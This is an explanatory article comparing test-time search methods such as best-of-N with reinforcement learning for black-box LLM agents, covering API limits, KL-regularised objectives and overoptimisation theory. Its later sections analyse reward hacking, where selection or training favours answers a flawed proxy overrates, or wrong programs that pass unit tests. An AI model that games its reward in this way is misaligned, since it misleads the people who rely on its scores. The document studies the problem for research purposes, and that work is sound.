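# Steering LLM agents without access to their weights: test-time search compared with reinforcement learning

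## What can be changed when a model's weights are closed

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. An LLM agent is a program that connects such a model to tools, so that the model's text can run a search, change a file or place an order.

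The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access through an API, an interface that takes text from a customer's program and returns text. An agent that runs on such a model is called a black-box agent. Its user can query the model but cannot read or change the weights, and so cannot apply reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train an agent for a particular job. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 as examples, and notes that users of such models often resort to improving the prompt or training an open-weight model as a substitute. Users can also turn to test-time search, which means drawing several answers, actions or whole runs from the unchanged model and keeping the better ones.

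### The agent loop

A customer might ask a shopping agent for waterproof hiking boots in size 42 that cost less than $80. A program puts this request into a prompt, together with a list of the actions the agent may take (search, click, buy), and sends it to the model. The model returns an action, such as a search for "waterproof hiking boots 42". The program runs the search, adds the results page to the prompt and calls the model again. If the model then returns a click on the third result, the program adds that product page to the prompt. This continues until the model returns "buy" or the program reaches its step limit. WebShop, a simulated store that Hwang and colleagues use as a test environment, has tasks of this kind.

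Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) uses it to describe a dozen kinds of LLM task. The state is the full situation at a given step, including things the agent cannot see, such as the stock in the warehouse. The observation is the part the agent does see, which here is the page. An action leads from one state to the next. A trajectory, or run, is the sequence of actions and observations in one attempt.

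An agent's policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. For an LLM agent, the policy is the model together with its prompt and tools, so changing the prompt changes the policy even if the weights stay the same. The base policy is the unmodified model that a search method samples from or that training starts from.

A reward is a number that measures how well the agent did. Li separates outcome rewards, given at the end of a run, from process rewards, given during it. If the shopping task has four requirements (hiking boots, waterproof, size, price), an outcome reward might be the share of them that the purchase meets. The agent might get a process reward for opening a suitable product page.

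The user rarely has the true reward at the moment of choosing, because it depends on whether the boots fit and keep water out, which no one knows before they arrive. The user relies instead on a proxy reward, perhaps a check that the word "waterproof" appears in the description. A verifier is anything that scores, accepts or compares candidates, such as a unit test for code, a reward model trained on human ratings, or a second LLM acting as judge. A value function estimates, from a point in the middle of a run, how much reward is still to come. It might give 0.8 to a page with suitable boots at $79 and size 42 in the menu, and 0.1 to a page of sandals. A value function can be trained on the agent's own past runs by pairing the states in them with the rewards that followed, and it acts as a verifier when it is used to choose between two candidate clicks.

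Two success rates appear in nearly every experiment. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the agent has the same chance p = 0.2 of solving every task on each attempt, pass@1 is 20% and pass@10 is 89%. That increase is most of the appeal of search. If the agent instead always solves one task in five and never solves the other four, pass@1 and pass@10 are both 20%, because extra attempts don't solve any more tasks. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n attempts per task, with n larger than k, count the c successes, compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), and average over tasks. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

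Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, even if nobody can tell which one did. But a customer wants only one pair of boots, so a person or a program has to choose among the attempts, and a bad verifier can choose a failure even when another attempt succeeded. Pass@k is therefore an upper limit on the success rate of selecting one of k attempts.

### What reinforcement learning does to the weights

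Reinforcement learning lets the agent try, scores the attempts, and then adjusts the weights so that the actions in good attempts become more probable and those in bad attempts less so. After many rounds the policy has shifted, and a single attempt succeeds more often. As Hwang and colleagues set it out, the usual objective for LLMs is the expected reward minus a penalty for distance from the base policy. The KL divergence measures that distance, and a coefficient β sets how much it costs. (A formula links the best policy under this objective to the reward and the base policy, and it is the reason some researchers expect selection to imitate training.)

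Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common method of this kind. The difficulty it addresses is that a raw score means little without a comparison. A score of 0.5 is poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a second model to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares attempts at the same task with one another. For a group of attempts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, attempt i gets the advantage

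Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Say the shopping agent makes four attempts at the boots task and scores 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The training program then moves the weights θ roughly in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(run i),

where π(run i) is the probability that the current policy gives to the agent's own tokens in that attempt, and ∇ is the gradient: for each weight, how much a small increase would raise the quantity that follows. The successful run becomes more probable, the failed one less so, and the two middling runs have no effect. GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can push the policy.

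The training program computes that gradient by passing backwards through every layer of the network, which requires access to the weights, and then writes new values into them. An API permits neither step. Some APIs return token probabilities, but these give only the likelihood of a text under the current weights, not how each weight affects that likelihood.

GRPO and a simple search both draw several attempts from the current policy, score them and rank them. GRPO then uses the ranking to change the weights, which takes a lot of compute once but leaves an agent that needs only one attempt per task. Search keeps the best attempt and discards the rest, so the next task starts from the same policy. GRPO also has a version of the coverage problem, because if every attempt in a group fails with the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal towards a solution.

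### What an API user can and cannot get

How much search is possible depends on what the vendor allows, and vendors change this from one model to the next. The rest of this section describes what they allowed in early December 2026 and includes the date of each change where OpenAI or Anthropic gives one.

Getting several samples is easy, though less convenient than it used to be. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists a parameter, n, that lets one request to the older Chat Completions API return up to 128 completions, and the customer pays for the tokens in all of them. The newer Responses API has no such parameter, and OpenAI's *migrate to responses*, a guide from after 26 August 2026, recommends sending a separate request for each candidate. Agents mostly have to use the Responses API because, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), only it supports tool calling with GPT-6 Astra (3 September)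 and the GPT-6.2 models (17 November).

Each separate request is billed at full price for the same history unless the vendor has cached it. GPT-6.1 Sol launched on 29 September 2026 at $2 per million input tokens, $2.50 per million to write input to the cache, $0.10 per million to read it back, and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose the shopping agent has a history of 20,000 tokens and its user wants ten candidates for the next click, each 500 tokens long. Without the cache, one candidate costs 4.5 cents and ten cost about 45 cents. If the first request writes the history to the cache and the other nine read it, the ten cost about 12 cents, less than three times the price of a single uncached candidate.

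Temperature controls how varied the samples are. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. Two related settings, top_p and top_k, exclude the least probable tokens. The Chat Completions reference allows temperatures from 0 to 2 but warns that support differs by model, and GPT-6 Astra has not accepted a custom temperature or top_p since its release on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's entry for GPT-6.2 on 17 November mentions neither setting.

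Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings. According to its migration guide, Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, accepted either a temperature or a top_p value, but not both. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state in the 7 October entry that using any of the three settings can return an error on its successor, Haiku 5.5. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic tells developers to omit all three. A 3 November note about watermarks suggests that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. Search still works under these restrictions, because repeated calls at the vendor's own setting produce different texts. But when ten candidate clicks are nearly identical, users of the new models can no longer raise the temperature to get more variety and have to vary the prompt instead.

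Token probabilities are also becoming unavailable. The Chat Completions reference lists an option to return log probabilities for each output token, with up to 20 alternatives at each position, but GPT-6 Astra returns none. Earlier models were inconsistent. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported getting some log probabilities from GPT-5.1 but said requests for them were usually refused across the GPT-5 series. Some search methods need these probabilities. Hwang and colleagues point out that earlier work on steering language models by sequential Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods, relied on the model's raw token scores and so cannot run on closed models. Their method, Agentic Monte Carlo, needs only the sampled actions and a separate value function.

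Current models also reason at length before they answer, and the user does not see that reasoning. According to an OpenAI guide that covers GPT-6.2, reasoning tokens are invisible but billed as output, and a response may use anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. A developer can ask for a summary. Haiku 5.5 likewise omits the text of its thinking unless the request asks for a summary, and Anthropic encrypts the thinking blocks it returns. A verifier therefore has to judge a click from the click itself and perhaps a summary of the reasons for it. If each of the ten candidates above comes with 5,000 reasoning tokens, those tokens alone cost 50 cents in total, and caching the history does not reduce that cost.

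Hidden reasoning also restricts how a search may branch. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's API drops stored reasoning if the developer edits anything earlier in the conversation, but not if they only add items at the end. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back a later thinking block. A search program can therefore copy a half-finished shopping run and continue it in two directions, since the shared history stays the same. It cannot rewrite an old results page in the middle of a run and keep the model's reasoning. Developers could once write the first words of the model's reply for it, but on Fable 5.2 this also returns an error.

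Vendors also sell extra computation per answer. OpenAI's models have an effort setting that ranges from none to max, depending on the model, and GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models add a "pro" mode that does more work per answer and bills for it at the ordinary token rate. Fable 5.2 has five effort levels. A search method that uses ten times the tokens ought to beat the same model at a higher effort setting, not just a single cheap attempt.

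### Training by request

Managed fine-tuning gives customers more control than a plain API but less than open weights. The customer uploads examples or a scoring rule, the vendor trains a private copy of the model, and the customer queries that copy without access to its weights. For a while this included reinforcement learning. OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning on 7 May 2025. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that verified organisations could use it on o4-mini, a small reasoning model, with their own grader. A developer could have trained o4-mini on the boots task by supplying only the code that counts how many requirements a purchase meets.

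OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it restricted access further, to organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 even these cannot start new jobs. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The cutoff for reinforcement learning is probably earlier. A poster in *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, another thread on the OpenAI forum, reported that o4-mini was the only model that supported it, and OpenAI had announced that it would shut that model down on 23 October 2026.

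Other vendors may still offer fine-tuning. After OpenAI's May announcement, the software company Tessl (2026) wrote on its blog that enterprise customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This report is second-hand, and "fine-tuning" often means training on example answers rather than reinforcement learning on a reward. Anyone planning to use either service would need to check which models it covers and what kind of training it runs.

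### Three places where search can act

With the weights out of reach, a user can still choose among finished runs, among next actions, or among versions of the agent itself.

The simplest method is whole-run selection, which means choosing among finished runs. The shopping agent makes four complete attempts, a verifier scores the four baskets, and the user buys the best one. Scoring finished results is usually easier than predicting them. However, the attempts must not affect one another or the outside world. If every run ends with a purchase, the agent places four orders. Whole-run selection therefore needs a separate copy of the environment for each run, or a rule that every run stops before the purchase.

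In per-step selection, the model proposes four actions at each step, a verifier or value function ranks them, and the program executes only the top one. A ten-step run then takes 40 model calls, the same number as four whole ten-step runs, but it needs only one environment and, in a shopping task, makes only one purchase. However, the actions must be ranked before their effects are known. Four options at each of ten steps also make about a million possible paths, and the agent follows only one. Agentic Monte Carlo falls between per-step selection and choosing among whole runs, since it runs several attempts in parallel and copies the promising ones before they finish.

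A program could also try an action, look at the result and go back if the result is poor, as a chess program does on its internal board. Whether this is possible depends on the task. In a table of task types, Li marks actions as reversible for plain reasoning and writing code, where going back means deleting text, irreversible for goal-directed conversation with a person, and "maybe" for web navigation. On the web, a program can easily go back from a search page but may not be able to undo an order.

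The last place to make changes is between attempts. After a failed run, the user or another LLM reads the record, finds that the agent never opened the size menu, and adds an instruction to the next attempt's prompt to open it before buying. The user can change the tools, memory or settings in the same way, keeping the versions that score well. The weights stay the same, but by the definition above the policy has changed, and the gain carries over to later tasks as a gain from training would. Selecting runs or actions carries nothing over, so the user has to repeat the search for each new task.

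The scientific question is whether choosing among a fixed model's outputs can achieve what training that model would, what resources it requires, and how it fails. The cleanest test applies search and reinforcement learning to the same base model, which must have open weights so that it can be trained. The owner of a black-box agent, however, chooses between searching with a strong closed model and training an open one that may be weaker. Search can come out ahead there just because it started from the better model, even if training would have improved that same model more. An experiment that compares search on one model with training on another can therefore show which option works better for the owner, but not whether search can match training on the same model.

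## Best-of-N selection with a reward model

Best-of-N is the simplest form of whole-run selection. A program draws N candidates from the base policy, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. The method needs only repeated samples, so it works on a closed model. It might substitute for reinforcement learning because the policy that training aims for can be written as the base policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward, and a user can do that reweighting with samples.

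### The policy that training aims at

Let y be one possible output, which may be a single answer or an agent's whole run. The base policy gives it probability π₀(y), and it earns reward r(y). KL-regularised reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the largest value of

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where both sums run over all possible outputs. The sum on the left is the expected reward, and the sum that β multiplies is the KL divergence from the base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe this as the problem that a whole family of training methods tries to solve.

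To find the best π, take out the factor −β and merge the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The quantity π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability, because its values over all outputs need not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting π* into the formula for J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, so maximising J means minimising the KL divergence between π and π*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the optimum is π*. Its probabilities are the base policy's probabilities times exp(reward/β), normalised.

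Suppose an agent completes a task on 20% of its attempts, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With β = 0.5, each successful run gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and each failed run a weight of 1, so π* succeeds 65% of the time. With β = 0.25, the weight of a success rises to e⁴ ≈ 55, and π* succeeds 93% of the time. A smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the base policy, so π* moves further from it.

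The formula for π* uses the base policy, which an API user can sample from, and the reward, which the user can at least estimate. It contains no gradients or weights. The normalizing constant Z is the obstacle. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that drawing even one token exactly from π* would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Sampling methods therefore draw a limited number of outputs and reweight those.

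Training also only approximates π*, because it has to fit one set of weights to many prompts, whereas the derivation finds the best policy for each prompt separately.

### How close best-of-N comes

With a perfect verifier, the success rate of best-of-N equals pass@N. For the same agent, which has a 20% success rate, pass@N is 67% for N = 5 and 96% for N = 15.

In this case best-of-N matches π* exactly. If the program breaks ties at random, selection multiplies the probability of every successful run by one factor and that of every failed run by another, just as the exponential weights do. Best-of-5 matches π* with β ≈ 0.48, and best-of-15 matches it with β ≈ 0.21. When the reward is right-or-wrong and the verifier is perfect, the user of a closed model can therefore get the policy that KL-regularised training aims for, but must run N attempts on every task.

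With graded rewards the match is only approximate, because best-of-N uses the order of the scores and ignores the gaps between them. Suppose no two outputs have the same score, and describe each output by its percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw from the base policy is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of N draws falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the percentile of the winner has density

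N u^(N−1).

This is the factor by which selection changes an output's probability. The best output becomes N times as probable, and no output gains more. For N = 15, the median output becomes about a thousand times less probable. Since u^(N−1) equals exp((N−1) log u), best-of-N exactly optimises the KL-regularised objective for a different reward, log u, with β = 1/(N−1).

The density also shows how far best-of-N moves from the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(N u^(N−1)) over the winners. The average of log u among them is −1/N, which gives

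KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula gives about 0.81 nats for N = 5 and about 1.77 for N = 15 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their proof assumes a finite number of possible outputs, each with a different score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that Mroueh later removed the need for distinct scores.

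The bound is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that N draws almost never include the same one twice. If the most probable output has probability δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ. The bound is loose when top-scoring outputs are common. In the 20% example, where all successes tie for the top score, the true divergences are 0.52 and 1.41 nats, while the bound gives 0.81 and 1.77. The true divergence cannot exceed log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats for any N, because selection can at most remove every failure.

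Soft best-of-N follows the formula for π* more literally. It draws N candidates as before, then picks one at random, choosing candidate i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/β). As β approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as β grows very large it becomes a single draw from the base policy. If β stays fixed while N grows, the method converges on π*. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Khalaf and colleagues found another close substitute, Best-of-Poisson, which is ordinary best-of-N with N set to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When the reward is the percentile itself, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base policy is within 0.007 nats of the optimum's at the same expected reward.

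Plain best-of-N also often comes close to KL-constrained reinforcement learning. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that the two are equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the text is generated. The paper also compared best-of-N with the optimal policy of equal KL budget on randomly generated examples. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between them never exceeded 0.01 nats for any N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

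So with an accurate reward, sampling can reach the policy that training aims at, but the number of samples needed depends on how far that policy is from the base model. Best-of-N moves at most log N − (N−1)/N nats from the base, so N has to grow exponentially with the distance, and a policy 10 nats away takes about 60,000 samples per task. Sequential Monte Carlo, which selects among unfinished runs, is one attempt to reduce this number. Best-of-N also can't make any output more than N times as probable, so best-of-100 can't raise the probability of a one-in-a-million solution above one in ten thousand.

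### When the score is only a proxy

For most tasks nobody has a perfect verifier. A common substitute is a reward model, an LLM whose last layer outputs a single score instead of token probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers train one. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better, and training adjusts the scores to fit the rule

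P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The reward model learns from a limited number of such comparisons between typical answers. Best-of-N then uses it to pick the most extreme answer in a large batch, the kind of answer its training data covers least.

Suppose that 20% of an agent's answers are correct, 79% are plainly wrong, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score above everything else on the reward model, perhaps because they are long, confident and well formatted. Best-of-N now succeeds only if the batch contains a correct answer and none of these overrated ones, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N. This probability is 64% for N = 5 and peaks at 83% for N = 14, then falls to 37% for N = 100 and 20% for N = 160, which is no better than a single unselected answer. The average reward-model score of the selected answer keeps rising with N. This is called reward overoptimisation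 or reward hacking, and unit tests that accept wrong programs can cause it too.

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-N selection to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and the winner's overestimate tends to grow with the number of bidders.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, held out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised answers from GPT-3-type models against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

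The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the curve for best-of-N followed

gold score = d (a − b d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Bigger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger policy did not help in this respect. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

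If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher score would still raise the true reward on average, though by less than the score suggests. If the noise and the true reward had equal variance, half of the apparent gain would be real. Such noise therefore doesn't explain the decline, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

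### Coverage, and why large N can hurt

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this pattern into theorems. They measure regret, the true reward that a method loses compared with some good target policy. Two quantities determine it. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of the proxy on outputs drawn from the base policy. The other is the coverage coefficient

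C = the average of π_target(y) / π₀(y) over outputs y from the target policy.

C is small when the base policy produces the target's outputs fairly often. If the target gives only correct answers, C is 5 when the base policy is correct 20% of the time and 1,000 when it is correct once in a thousand attempts.

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bound on the regret of best-of-N is

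C/N + ε√N.

The term C/N is the risk that none of the N candidates is good, and it falls as N grows. The term ε√N is the damage from selecting candidates that the proxy overrates, and it grows with N. With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.53 at N = 10, falls to its minimum of 0.15 at N = 100, and rises to 0.32 at N = 1,000. These figures illustrate the trade-off and don't predict any particular system's results. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret does grow like ε√N, so the rise is not just a result of a loose proof.

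No method that samples from the base policy and queries the proxy can guarantee a regret below about ε√C. Even with the best N, the regret of best-of-N in bad cases is at least about ε^(2/3), which is larger than ε√C when ε is small. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict in choosing N, since finding a good answer requires a large N but staying among answers that the proxy scores reliably requires a small one.

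Best-of-N does much better on right-or-wrong tasks. The risk of finding no good candidate on these tasks falls exponentially with N, like exp(−N/C), so a modest N is enough and the proxy's errors have less chance to affect the selection. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee.

### Softer and more cautious selection

Huang and colleagues proposed a method that separates the two jobs, called InferenceTimePessimism. The program draws N candidates and scores them. It then computes a threshold λ such that the weights

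w = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

average 1 over the batch. After that it goes through the candidates in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The weights come from replacing the KL penalty in the training objective with a χ² penalty, which charges more for making rare outputs much more probable. They grow in a straight line with the score, whereas the weights in π* grow exponentially. With β = 0.1, a score of 1 gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the exponential weight of a score of 0.5. With linear weights and a threshold of zero, it gets twice the weight.

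Because the weights are linear, no output becomes more than roughly 1/β times as probable as before (for rewards up to 1), whatever N is, so extra samples can't weaken the guarantee. Sampling also takes fewer draws than for π*, which can need as many as exp(1/β). The program uses only sampled outputs and their scores, not token probabilities, so it would work with an API that returns only text.

They tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). For each question they generated about 20,000 responses and drew subsets of these to simulate selection. The results below are for Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, with four reward models of increasing size. Each number is the percentage increase in accuracy over the base policy. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic method could use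 at most that many.

| Task | Method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K | Pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU | Pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH | Pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

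The choice of reward model made far more difference than the choice between best-of-N and the pessimistic method. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse on GSM8K than taking one answer at random. The pessimistic method removed that loss but did barely better than a random answer. With Llama-RM, the two methods performed equally well. Many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the other two benchmarks. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but tested best-of-N only at one very large N.

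Khalaf and colleagues tried to find the right N for best-of-N rather than replace the method. They call the point where the true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold. They proved that for best-of-N and similar methods, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but the theorem also allows steady improvement. The theorem is useful in practice because a curve with one peak is easy to search. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score.

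The first test used 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, generated with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The proxy reward was designed to agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when only the top 5% of responses were affected, soft best-of-N with the best β got about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N once N reached about 50.

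A second test used proxies with natural errors. The gold reward was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, and the proxies were Pythia models with 44 million parameters. Khalaf and colleagues trained the proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% label noise, and repeated each training run with four random seeds. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where the gold reward rose and then fell as N increased, stopping at the right N recovered the peak, and soft best-of-N with the right β reached the peak value without the later fall. In some runs, optimizing the proxy lowered the gold reward from the start, so the best setting was to ignore the proxy and use the base policy.

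HedgeTune needs true scores for the calibration sample, which have to be obtained at least once from human raters or a much stronger judge. The tuned setting will also suit only tasks that resemble the sample. Aminian and colleagues bounded the regret of soft best-of-N and likewise found that the softening helps most when the proxy is poor.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that exponential weights suit some prompts and linear weights suit others. When high scores are very rare in a batch, the program needs weights that strongly favor high scores to pick out the few excellent candidates. When many candidates score near the maximum, such weights gain little and mostly amplify the proxy's errors. For each prompt, their method uses the top √N scores to estimate how crowded the upper end is, then picks a weighting between exponential and linear.

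Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with N up to 1,024. As N grew, the true reward from best-of-N and soft best-of-N tended to rise and then decline, while the pessimistic method stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic method and avoided the decline. Hsu and colleagues warn that the method's estimate is noisy below about 50 samples. With ten candidates, the estimate would use only three scores. This makes the method hard to use for agents, because each candidate may be a long and expensive run.

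### Counting wins instead of reward

Whether best-of-N is suboptimal depends on how one measures success. Sriraman and Block (2026) reopened the question in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Block also co-wrote the earlier paper with Huang). They measured success by win rate instead of expected reward. Win rate is the chance that the selected output beats a fresh output from the base policy, counting ties as half. They also replaced the proxy's squared error with its pairwise error, which is the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order.

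They argue that this is closer to practice, because developers train reward models on comparisons and evaluators often report win rates. Squared error is also an odd measure here, because doubling every proxy score would change it but not the candidate that best-of-N picks.

Under these measures, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most

N ε + (the part of the target policy beyond the reach of N samples),

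where ε is now the pairwise error. The part beyond reach is the probability that the target policy gives to outputs in excess of N times their probability under the base policy. Sriraman and Block also proved a matching lower bound for every method that works by sampling and scoring. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They went on to construct cases in which the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues does worse on win rate than an alternative of their own, by as large a factor as one likes.

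The two papers are consistent with each other. In the cases where best-of-N does badly on expected reward, the proxy is badly wrong about a few rare outputs with extreme rewards. Win rate counts each of these as one win or one loss, regardless of the size of the reward. For example, a shopping agent that usually finds slightly better boots than the base policy would, but orders a hundred pairs once in a hundred runs, would have an excellent win rate, even though its owner would be right to stop using it. For right-or-wrong tasks, which include many agent tasks, win rate and expected reward agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

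The user still has to choose N, because the term N ε grows with it. If the proxy misorders 5% of pairs, the bound guarantees nothing by N = 20, even without the constants. Sriraman and Block's alternative is simpler than the χ² method. The user picks a number M, draws N candidates, and returns one at random from the top N/M. With M = 10 and N = 200, the choice is among the best 20. A larger N only locates the top tenth more precisely, so extra samples do no harm. In the earlier example with 1% flawed answers, the top tenth of a large batch is 10% flawed and 90% correct, so this rule succeeds about 90% of the time, while best-of-N peaks at 83% and then collapses. The user still has to choose M, and a very small M would include plainly wrong answers too.

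### The same error in reinforcement learning

Training against a proxy has the same weakness, because π* then contains the proxy's score in place of the true reward, and lowering β does the same damage as raising N. In the example with 1% flawed answers, suppose that plainly wrong answers score 0, correct ones 1 and flawed ones 1.2. Then π* is correct 84% of the time with β = 0.25, but 27% of the time with β = 0.05, because most of the probability has moved to the flawed answers.

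Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, whereas π* also depends on their size. If the flawed answers score 3 instead of 1.2, best-of-14 still succeeds 83% of the time, but π* with β = 0.25 succeeds less than 1% of the time. A KL penalty therefore protects poorly against a proxy that makes a few very large errors. Best-of-N is safer in this respect because it can't make any output more than N times as probable.

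Gao and colleagues compared the two methods directly, using Proximal Policy Optimization for the training. The gold score under reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve,

gold score = d (a − b log d),

with its own values of a and b. Training used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach a given improvement and to start doing harm. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two, since training can change a policy in many ways that have nothing to do with reward. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold, but it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N. So in that experiment search did not fully match training, even though both used the same proxy.

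They ran most of the training without an explicit KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Another defence available in training is to pause, collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. By their formula, splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b d log k, if a and b stay the same across rounds.

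*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. With GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward, these methods' win rates fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

How far it is worth optimising depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

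√(min(log M, K)),

where M is here the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the optimisation may use. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The data consisted of 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which they paired into as many as 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-N and for a policy reweighted by the proxy's scores, which is the kind of policy that KL-regularised training aims at.

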